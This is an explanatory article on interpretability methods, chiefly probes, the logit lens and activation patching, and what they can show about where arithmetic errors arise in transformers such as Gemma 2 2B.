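# Locating computation errors in transformers with probes of their internal states

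## How a transformer produces an answer, and how its internal states are read

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It passes a text through a stack of layers and assigns a score to every item that could come next. Transformers make mistakes in arithmetic and counting. For some of these mistakes, a small classifier trained on the network's internal states, called a probe, can often recover the right answer. Researchers use probes to investigate whether an error began in representing the question, computing the result, or turning a computed result into printed digits.

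In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, sums such as "327 + 471 =", whose answer is 798. Following this sum through the model shows what a probe can read.

### From eight tokens to one digit

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so the sum becomes eight tokens: 3, 2, 7, +, 4, 7, 1 and =. The full prompt also contains instructions and two worked examples. The model produces the answer one digit at a time too. The first token after the equals sign is the hundreds digit, so the model must produce the 7 before the 9 and the 8.

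The model turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds to that vector twice, once through an attention block and once through a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, a term that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write $\mathbf{h}_i^{l}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. In the standard form, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer does the following:

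$$\mathbf{m}_i^{l} = \mathbf{h}_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(\mathbf{h}_1^{l-1}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_i^{l-1})$$

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{l} = \mathbf{m}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(\mathbf{m}_i^{l})$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_i^{l}$ is the state halfway through the layer. The formulas leave out the normalisation steps inside each layer, and individual models differ from them in the details.

An attention block computes a weighted sum over the states at the current position and all earlier ones, so it can copy information from one token to another. An MLP block has access only to the state at a single position, which it multiplies by a matrix, passes through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Any information about the 3 in 327 or the 4 in 471 in the state at the equals sign must therefore have come through attention.

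Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced this flow of information in GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. Using two questions that differed only in their operands, they saved the output of one block while the model processed the first question and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the second. They then measured how far probability shifted from the second question's answer to the first's. At the last token position, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects.

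In a control experiment where the two questions had the same result (25 + 7 and 14 + 18, for instance), the effect of the late MLPs dropped sharply, while the attention layers with the largest effect stayed much the same. This suggests that attention carries the operands to the last position and the late MLPs add information about the result. Stolfo and colleagues checked the finding on three other models, but not on Gemma.

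The output layer follows the last transformer layer, $L$. It consists of a final normalisation (LN), which rescales the state, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary.

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(\mathbf{h}^{L})\, W_U\big)$$

The product gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If 7 has the highest score at the equals sign, the model normally outputs 7, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next digit.

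Because the final state is a sum, each token's score is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show that each block adds its own contribution to that score, if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything up to layer 20 puts 7 ahead of 6 by three points, and the later blocks then raise 6 by five points relative to 7. The model prints 6, even though no block has removed the signal for 7. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do delete information, so it is not guaranteed to persist.

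### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the internal states of a transformer whose weights are frozen. To build one for the hundreds digit, a researcher runs the transformer on several hundred sums, stores the state at the equals sign after some layer, and pairs each state $\mathbf{h}$ with a label $y$ between 0 and 9.

The simplest version is linear regression. It has one weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$, and the researcher rounds its output to the nearest whole number:

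$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Multi-class logistic regression has a separate weight vector for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score:

$$P(y = i \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Linear regression works only if the digits lie in numerical order along a single direction. The logistic version works without this order, as long as the states for each digit score highest on that digit's own vector. Researchers also use small neural networks as probes, and probes with a circular output, which suit digits that lie around a ring.

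Training adjusts a probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, a probe can easily fit the labels by chance, so it should be judged by its accuracy on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Sun and colleagues used 800 sums, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Both operands had three digits and the total stayed below 1,000, so the hundreds digit of the correct answer was always between 2 and 9. If those eight digits were equally common, a random guess would be right about one time in eight.

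It also matters whether a probe's training labels are the digits the model printed or the correct digits. For a model as accurate as Gemma, these are nearly always the same, and they differ only where the model makes an error. Sun and colleagues therefore balanced their data between right and wrong answers. With a random sample, a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have looked like one that had learned to predict the correct answer.

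Repeating this procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. The logistic probe's held-out accuracy on the digit Gemma was about to print rose with depth and levelled off at around 92% in the last four or five layers. Linear regression stayed poor at every layer. Small neural-network probes could recover the individual digits of the two operands much earlier, with accuracies between 88% and 100% at layer 5. Whether a quantity can be decoded therefore depends on the kind of probe, the layer and the position, and a claim that it can be decoded should specify all three.

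The layer where accuracy climbs in such a curve may not be the layer where the model computes the answer. Henry (2026) found in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that, across 29 models and 17 concepts, the direction that best separated examples of a concept from non-examples turned substantially over the layers in which the concept took shape. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of such a stretch was 0.285, where 1 would mean no turn and 0 a right angle. The layer where a probe works best may therefore just be the layer where the information is easiest to extract. Henry is an independent researcher whose revised version withdraws several earlier claims, and concepts such as formality differ considerably from digits, so the size of the effect in arithmetic remains unknown.

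### The logit lens

Training a classifier is one way to read an intermediate state. Another is to apply the model's own output layer to it ahead of time, which is the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(\mathbf{h}^{l}) = \text{LN}(\mathbf{h}^{l})\, W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting every later update to zero, which gives a ranking of tokens at layer $l$ as if the remaining layers did not exist. One can also think of $W_U$ as a probe with the whole vocabulary as its classes. An ordinary probe is trained separately and can learn to detect the right answer in whatever form it takes, whereas the logit lens uses the model's own output weights and detects the answer only in the form that the output layer responds to.

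The logit lens can mislead, particularly in early layers, because an intermediate state may not encode information in the same directions as the final state. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. So if the logit lens doesn't show a 7 at layer 15, that is weak evidence that the state doesn't encode one. Their tuned lens corrects for these problems with a learned linear map and offset at each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, right or wrong, so when the model makes a mistake, the lens's target is that mistake.

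### Changing a state instead of reading it

Probes and the logit lens are observational methods. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, distinguishes these methods, which show what a model represents, from interventional methods, which alter a state to show what the model uses. A model uses information, in this sense, if changing that information changes the output. Studies of arithmetic errors repeatedly use three interventions.

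Ablation means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and recording how the answers change. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states unlike any it normally enters, in which case the damage may be weak evidence of the component's usual role.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run, layer or position, as Stolfo and colleagues did with their paired questions. If inserting a state from a run whose answer ends in 7 changes the last digit of another run's answer from 6 to 7, that state carries something that helps determine the digit.

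Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the state during a run, $\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{u}$. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from a difference between average states. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses the mean state on hazards that a model detected minus the mean state on hazards that it missed, scaled to unit length.

### Three places where an error can arise

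Now suppose the model answers 698. This is a realistic mistake. Of the 319,972 sums that Sun and colleagues gave to Gemma, it got 3,329 wrong, and all but one of these wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. About two thirds also had the wrong tens digit.

The error could be an encoding failure, in which the network represents an input incorrectly. If it represents the 3 in 327 as a 2, every later step can work correctly and the answer will still be 698, because 227 + 471 = 698. A probe for the first operand should then return the wrong digit, and a probe for the correct result should fail to recover it.

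In a computation failure, the network represents both operands correctly but does not form the right result from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports this pattern in DeepSeek V3, a large open model. The researchers asked the model to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. When the model answered correctly, the logit lens showed both numbers at the dots and then their sum in the last layers. When it answered incorrectly, the logit lens still showed both numbers but not the sum. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. That is the natural reading, although a trained probe might have found a sum in a form that the logit lens misses.

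That possibility would be a readout failure, in which the network forms the right result but the result does not determine the output token. This can happen when the 7 lies mostly along directions to which the output layer gives little weight. It can also happen through overwriting, when a later block adds a signal for a wrong answer that outweighs the right one, as in the invented scores above. Because overwriting works by addition, the 7 should still be decodable after the 6 has the higher score.

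| Failure behind the answer 698 | Operand digits | Correct digit, 7, at the equals sign | Logit lens at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | At least one decoded wrongly | Not decodable | 6 emerges, never 7 |
| Computation | Decodable | Not decodable at any layer | 6 emerges, never 7 |
| Readout, weak signal | Decodable | Decodable in later layers | 7 never leads |
| Readout, overwriting | Decodable | Decodable, including after the 6 takes over | 7 leads, then 6 overtakes it |

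These idealised patterns assume that the probe reads a result from the state rather than computing it from the operands. The last column also assumes a layer where the logit lens is reliable.

Even on those assumptions, the readout rows don't show which layers caused an error. Suppose a probe recovers the 7 at layer 20 of 26, but the model prints 6. The layers after 20 may have caused the error by adding the signal for 6. Or the state at layer 20 may already have contained a stronger signal for 6 alongside the 7, in which case the later layers only passed on a mistake from earlier layers. A probe for the correct digit gives the same reading in both cases. Distinguishing them requires measuring the 6 as well as the 7, and showing that the later layers caused the error also requires changing those layers in a way that turns the 6 back into a 7.

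## What a successful probe does and does not establish

### The operands already determine the answer

A state that contains the digits of 327 and 471 also contains the information that their sum begins with 7, whether or not the model has added them. A strong enough probe could decode the two numbers and add them itself.

The probe would not need to be very strong. Suppose the value of each operand digit lies along its own direction in the state. Some linear function of the state then equals the total, $s$, and a multi-class logistic probe can give each digit $i$ the score

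$$\text{score}_i = 2ic - i^2, \qquad c = \frac{s}{100} - 0.495$$

This equals $c^2 - (i - c)^2$, so the whole number nearest to $c$ gets the highest score. For every total from 200 to 999, that number is the hundreds digit. If $s$ is 798, for example, $c$ is 7.485 and the probe returns 7, whether or not the model has computed 798.

When the model gets a problem wrong, a probe like this would still give the right answer if the model had represented the operands correctly. Every computation failure would then look like a readout failure, so Sun and colleagues also probed Gemma for the operands.

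Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a general argument of this kind. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and probes for grammatical properties such as part of speech. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

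$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The last term is unknown in practice. But the average log loss of any probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is at least as large, so every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex. They reject the distinction between a probe finding structure in the representation and learning the task itself, because the two are no different in terms of information.

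Pimentel and colleagues also show that if no two sentences produce the same states, one could in principle recover the sentence from BERT's states. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT, which makes probing look rather pointless. Likewise, a perfect probe would find the 7 in Gemma's states because of how addition works. They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they do not define ease of extraction.

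### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition that fits. They start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average log loss that any allowed predictor can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

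Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with predicting from no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, it also depends on which predictors the set contains. As an invented example, suppose the hundreds digit has eight equally common values, and so 3 bits of uncertainty, and the best logistic regression predicts it with a loss of 2.8 bits at layer 5 and 0.5 bits at layer 22. The usable information about the digit has risen from 0.2 to 2.5 bits, even if the operands were fully present at layer 5.

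Xu and colleagues use encryption to illustrate how computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, since unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But a language classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information about the topic. A transformer can likewise create usable information about a sum by adding the operands.

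A successful logistic probe establishes that a logistic regression can easily extract the answer at that layer and position. This is useful to know because the output layer is also a matrix multiplication after a normalisation step, so an output layer with suitable weights could respond to the same information. Whether Gemma's output layer does depends on its weights.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use another measure of ease: the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that needs a complicated rule therefore scores worse than one that reaches the same accuracy with a simple rule.

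### What later layers can add

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no function of $X$ can have more mutual information with $Y$ than $X$ itself has. Write $\mathbf{H}^{l}$ for the states at all positions after layer $l$. The next layer computes $\mathbf{H}^{l+1}$ from $\mathbf{H}^{l}$ alone, so

$$I(Y; \mathbf{H}^{l+1}) \leq I(Y; \mathbf{H}^{l})$$

A layer can add information about the answer to one position, although it cannot add any to the whole set of positions. Before the first layer, the state at the equals sign is the same for every sum, so it contains no information about the answer. Attention then brings in the operand digits from other positions, which can raise the information at the equals sign to the full 3 bits.

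An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't add information to that position in this strict sense. The late MLPs in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments therefore added only usable information.

This also changes how to interpret a falling probe curve. If a probe recovers the 7 at layer 18 but not at layer 24, the later layers may have removed the information or converted it into a form that this kind of probe can't extract.

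A probe can recover an answer the model did not give. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that earlier probing work recovered correct answers from the states behind false statements. This is less surprising than it may seem, because a single output token preserves very little of the information in the model's internal state.

### Control tasks, permuted labels and held-out values

A probe can memorise the answer as well as compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45. They also built a control task that gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and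 memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

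A control task for sums needs a feature that recurs between training and test examples, such as the operands' leading digits. Two three-digit operands with a total below 1,000 have only 36 possible pairs of leading digits, so a training set of 560 sums contains each pair about 16 times on average. For the pair 3 and 4, the total begins with 7 or 8, depending on whether there is a carry. A probe that memorised the more common answer for each pair would be right on about 57% of all such sums. To detect such memorisation, one could assign each pair a random digit and train the same probe on those labels.

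One could also leave some pairs of leading digits out of training. If no training sum has the leading digits 3 and 4, a probe that memorises pairs will have no memorised answer for 327 + 471 in the test set.

Another check is to shuffle the correct labels among the examples, retrain the probe, and see how much accuracy remains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows why the details of the shuffle matter. Its probes predicted whether patching in a state from a written-out chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

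The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and compared probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers disagree about how useful selectivity is. Pimentel and colleagues object that it favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where it ranked methods wrongly. A method that other tests had shown to be highly selective reached 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared. The paper attributes the error to the assumption that the model's representations can't help predict random labels.

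A bigger problem for arithmetic is that a probe can pass all of these checks by adding the operands itself. Such a probe fails on random labels and succeeds on held-out pairs, just as it would if it detected a result the model had computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That inference is reasonable when the alternative is that the probe memorised the labels, but not when the probe can compute them.

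In some fields, it helps to compare probes with classifiers given only the raw input. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison for part of speech and found that BERT's states beat fixed word vectors, which ignore context, in only five of eleven languages.

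For a sum, the scoring formula above shows that a classifier given the digit values can be perfect, so the probe cannot beat it. A more useful comparison is the same kind of probe trained on the equals sign at an early layer, after attention has moved the operand information there. Its accuracy indicates how much of the addition the probe can do by itself, although the operands may also become easier to extract in later layers.

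### Accuracy on error cases

Even a sound probe can have a high accuracy that says little about the model's errors. Let $a$ be the probe's held-out accuracy on the correct digit and $e$ the share of held-out sums that the model gets wrong. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on the sums the model gets right and on the error cases:

$$a = (1 - e)\,a_{\text{right}} + e\,a_{\text{error}}$$

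The probe can't do better than 100% on the sums the model gets right. Setting $a_{\text{right}} = 1$ gives the lowest possible accuracy on error cases:

$$a_{\text{error}} \geq \frac{a - (1 - e)}{e} = 1 - \frac{1 - a}{e}$$

If this is negative, the bound is zero. A probe with 92% accuracy gets 80 of every 1,000 sums wrong, and in the worst case the model also got all 80 wrong.

| Model error rate | Error cases in 1,000 sums | Fewest the probe can get right | Guaranteed accuracy on error cases |
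|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 420 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An overall accuracy of 92% can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on the share of wrong answers in the test data. Balancing right and wrong answers, as Sun and colleagues did, raises the minimum accuracy on error cases that this figure implies, but researchers should still report that accuracy separately.

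Studies should also report how many error cases they tested. A test set of 240 sums, half of them errors, has 120 error cases, and an accuracy of 80% on these has a 95% margin of error of about seven points. The right baseline for these cases also depends on which errors the model makes. If most of its wrong digits are one away from the correct digit, guessing at random between the two neighbours of the printed digit would be right in nearly half of the error cases, compared with one in eight for a guess among all the digits.

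### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers usually probe every layer and report the best result. This overstates accuracy, because chance helps determine which layer scores highest. Suppose the true accuracy on 120 error cases is 50% at each of 26 layers. Each measurement has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and if the measurement errors were independent across layers, the highest of the 26 scores would average about 59%. Neighbouring layers share most of their state, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another removes this inflation.

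Counting an error case as intact if the probe returns the right digit at *any* layer is far worse, because 26 independent random guesses among eight digits would include the right one 97% of the time.

The best layer can also depend on the measure. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but higher selectivity on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Henry found that a layer just past the region where a concept took shape was better than the layer with peak separation in 341 of 493 pairs of model and concept. But it was better than control layers of matched depth in only 263 pairs, no better than chance. The advantage came from probing later in the network, not from the boundary of the region.

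The probe's position also matters because the output layer receives only the final state at the equals sign when it chooses the hundreds digit. The last digit of 471 comes after all the other operand digits, so the model could already compute the total there. If a probe finds the hundreds digit, 7, at that position but not at the equals sign, the result may never have reached the equals sign. The finding would therefore not show that the output layer failed to respond to an intact result.

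A probe's performance also depends on where within a layer it is applied. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight places inside each layer of nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. At each place, they averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a text and trained logistic regressions on 24 text-classification tasks. In eight of the nine models, the best place was the output of the second normalisation step (the rescaled state that the MLP receives), usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. The residual stream at the end of a layer was not the best place in any model.

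Using the second normalisation step at 60% depth improved accuracy by 2.44 points on average over the final residual stream. Using the residual stream at the same depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Odonnat and colleagues call the best combination for each model an "oracle" choice, because finding it requires the test results.

By the data-processing inequality, the normalised state can't contain more information than the state it is computed from, so this is another difference in usable information. The search for the best probe can also lead away from the question about errors, because the output of the second normalisation step at 60% depth goes to an MLP in the middle of the network and never directly to the output layer. Averages over whole texts are also very different from a single digit at an equals sign, so the best place to probe for arithmetic may be elsewhere.

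### Decodable information that the model does not use

Information can be decodable at the right position and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a toy model's state is two numbers, $\mathbf{h} = (p, q)$, where $q$ always equals the correct digit but $p$ is sometimes wrong. If the output layer gives digit $i$ the score $2ip - i^2$, the model prints the digit nearest to $p$ and ignores $q$. For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, which is 7, the state is (6, 7) and the model prints 6.

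A probe that returns $q$ is right on every sum, including those the model gets wrong. Yet setting $q$ to zero doesn't change the model's answer, while setting $p$ to 7 corrects it. The error arose when earlier layers computed $p$. Although the state contains the right result, this is not a readout failure, because $q$ has no influence even on the sums that the model gets right. No probe for the correct digit can reveal where the error arose.

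Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties they don't need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed these encoders, and others trained on the same amount of ordinary data, for the tense of new sentences.

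For an encoder that averaged its internal states over the words, probe accuracy was 82.9% with ordinary training data and 82.8% with only past-tense data (chance was 50%). Across four encoders and three grammatical properties, the difference never exceeded three points. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so memorising words can't explain the result.

Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but was still about the same in both conditions. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of a set of letter strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

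These encoders were small and were not transformers, and the answer to a sum is relevant to a model that has to print it. But the experiments show that a network can preserve information merely because it was in the input. The operands of a sum are also in the input, and they are enough to make the answer decodable.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from the model's states and measuring the effect on word prediction. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the states to remove the classifier's directions, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They first did this at BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Without any removal, BERT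 predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
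| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe detected the start and end of phrases in BERT's states with accuracy far above the baseline, but removing this information did no harm, while removing part-of-speech information did a great deal. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states did nearly as much damage as removing that information.

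The layers where a probe succeeds are also a poor guide to the layers where the information matters for word prediction. With the word visible, a probe could decode its coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. But removing the part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where word prediction fell about 41 points further than in the random control.

Elazar and colleagues note that their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, that later layers sometimes recover this information, and that the removed directions may also carry other properties. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end. When they hid the word from the input and removed phrase information from the middle layers, word prediction did get slightly worse. So a finding that a model does not use some information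 applies only to the layer and task tested.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model can't use the information. Elazar and colleagues assume that a model can't use information that a probe can't predict better than chance. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a counterexample from Nadaf (2026), who steered models with function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering changed the output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

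Probes can still help explain errors if researchers connect them to interventions. For example, researchers can ablate components and check whether the probe's accuracy and the model's output depend on the same ones. They can also train a probe on the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* labels each state by what happened when it was patched in, so a probe trained on these labels predicts whether a state can change the model's answer. A probe's accuracy on the correct digit can't show this on its own.

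## Probing simple arithmetic when the model's answer is wrong

Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, so Sun and colleagues selected 800 examples of which about half were errors. They drew 100 sums for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 that the model printed. At every layer, they trained probes on the model's state at the equals sign, some to predict the printed digit and others to predict the correct digit.

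### Digits around a ring

The researchers plotted the states along the directions in which they varied most. At layer 15, the states for different hundreds digits showed no clear separation. At layer 25, they formed clusters arranged roughly in a circle. The circular probe fits this arrangement:

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h},\; \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{h}), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\theta$$

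The two weight vectors map the state to a point on a plane, and atan2 returns the point's angle around the origin. The ten digits divide the circle into steps of 36 degrees, so a point at 252 degrees gives a 7.

A logistic probe or a small neural network can also read the digit from this ring. The logistic probe's ten weight vectors can point outwards at 36-degree intervals, so that the digit whose vector is closest in angle to the state gets the highest score. The circular probe needs only two weight vectors, yet all three kinds of probe levelled off at about the same accuracy, which supports the idea that Gemma arranges the digits in a ring.

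Linear regression fails on a ring because it measures position along a single line, and most positions on that line match two points on the ring. If the digits 2 to 9 sat exactly at their places on the ring, the best linear fit would return 7.75 for both 7 and 9, and 3.25 for both 2 and 4. After rounding, it would be right only for 3, 5, 6 and 8. Those predictions lie within about 0.2 of a rounding boundary, so a little noise would make them wrong too.

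### The correct digit in the error cases

In the last layers, the circular, logistic and neural-network probes all predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, about as accurately as they predicted the printed digit. Sun and colleagues do not report accuracy on error cases separately. But half of the sums were wrong, so by the bound in the previous section, an overall accuracy of 90% implies at least 80% on the error cases.

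By the same reasoning, the printed-digit probe, which is 92% accurate overall, is at least 84% accurate on the error cases. The two probes must therefore both be right together on at least 64% of those cases. So when Gemma prints 6 instead of 7, one probe can usually recover the 6 from the model's late states while the other recovers the 7.

This doesn't show which digit the network formed first. If it formed the 7 and a later layer then added a stronger 6, probes should be able to decode the correct digit at an earlier layer than the printed one. The two published accuracy curves show no sign of that order, since they rise over much the same layers. However, each curve averages over right and wrong answers, which could hide a difference when the model is wrong.

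### Does the probe do the addition?

To check whether their probes were adding the operands themselves, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes at layer 5 to predict each operand digit:

| Digit | First operand | Second operand |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tens | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Ones | 95.0% | 100% |

They reasoned that a probe that could add would succeed at any layer where the operands could be decoded. If errors in decoding the six operand digits were independent, all six would be right for about 78% of sums, and a probe that added them would be right at least that often. But probes predicted the correct digit with high accuracy only in much deeper layers, so it is unlikely that they simply read the operands and added them.

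The probes could still be adding the operands themselves, because extracting one digit is easier to learn than extracting six and adding them, and each probe had only 560 training examples. If the operands become easier to extract with depth, a probe might fail to add them at layer 5 and succeed at layer 22. Operand accuracies at the later layers would help to settle this.

The logistic probe in the previous section that could add by itself needed the value of each operand digit to lie along its own direction. If the digits were stored that way, linear regression could add them too, and rounding its output would give the correct hundreds digit. But linear regression performed poorly at every layer, which is further evidence that the logistic probe probably doesn't add in this way. The neural-network probe could still combine digits stored in some other form.

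Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result" than that they recover a clean representation of the correct answer. In their view, the evidence does not justify the latter claim, and the model may fail to fully decode the partial information through its output layer.

Such refinement could go quite far, because the training set contained around 280 error cases labelled with the correct digit, from which a probe could learn the model's typical errors. Suppose Gemma often printed a 6 for totals just above 700. A state that encoded "close to 700" and "about to print 6" would then be enough for the probe to return 7, even if the model had never computed the 7. The correct digit would be decodable, but the error would still be a computation failure.

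One way to test this would be to train a probe only on sums that the model gets right, then apply it to the error cases. Since the probe would have no mistakes to learn from, getting the correct digit from it would be good evidence that the model had formed the correct result. If the probe returned the printed digit instead, the result would be ambiguous, because the correct and printed digits are identical throughout its training data.

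### Detecting errors and prompting again

The researchers also built five error detectors. Three of them pair a probe for the printed digit with a probe for the correct digit, and report an error when the two disagree. These pairs are circular, logistic or neural-network probes. A fourth is a single neural network trained directly on whether the model was right. The last trains two circular probes together and turns the difference between their angles into a probability of being right:

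$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}}$$

Equal angles give a probability of only 0.5, so after training the two angles can't simply stand for the two digits. This detector must find some other difference between right and wrong answers.

Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, and the best reached 95.4%. Such accuracy doesn't require the state to contain the correct answer, because if Gemma's mistakes are concentrated in a recognisable type of sum, a detector could learn to recognise that type. The reported baseline is 50%, the accuracy of always giving the same verdict. A classifier trained on the operands alone would be a more informative comparison.

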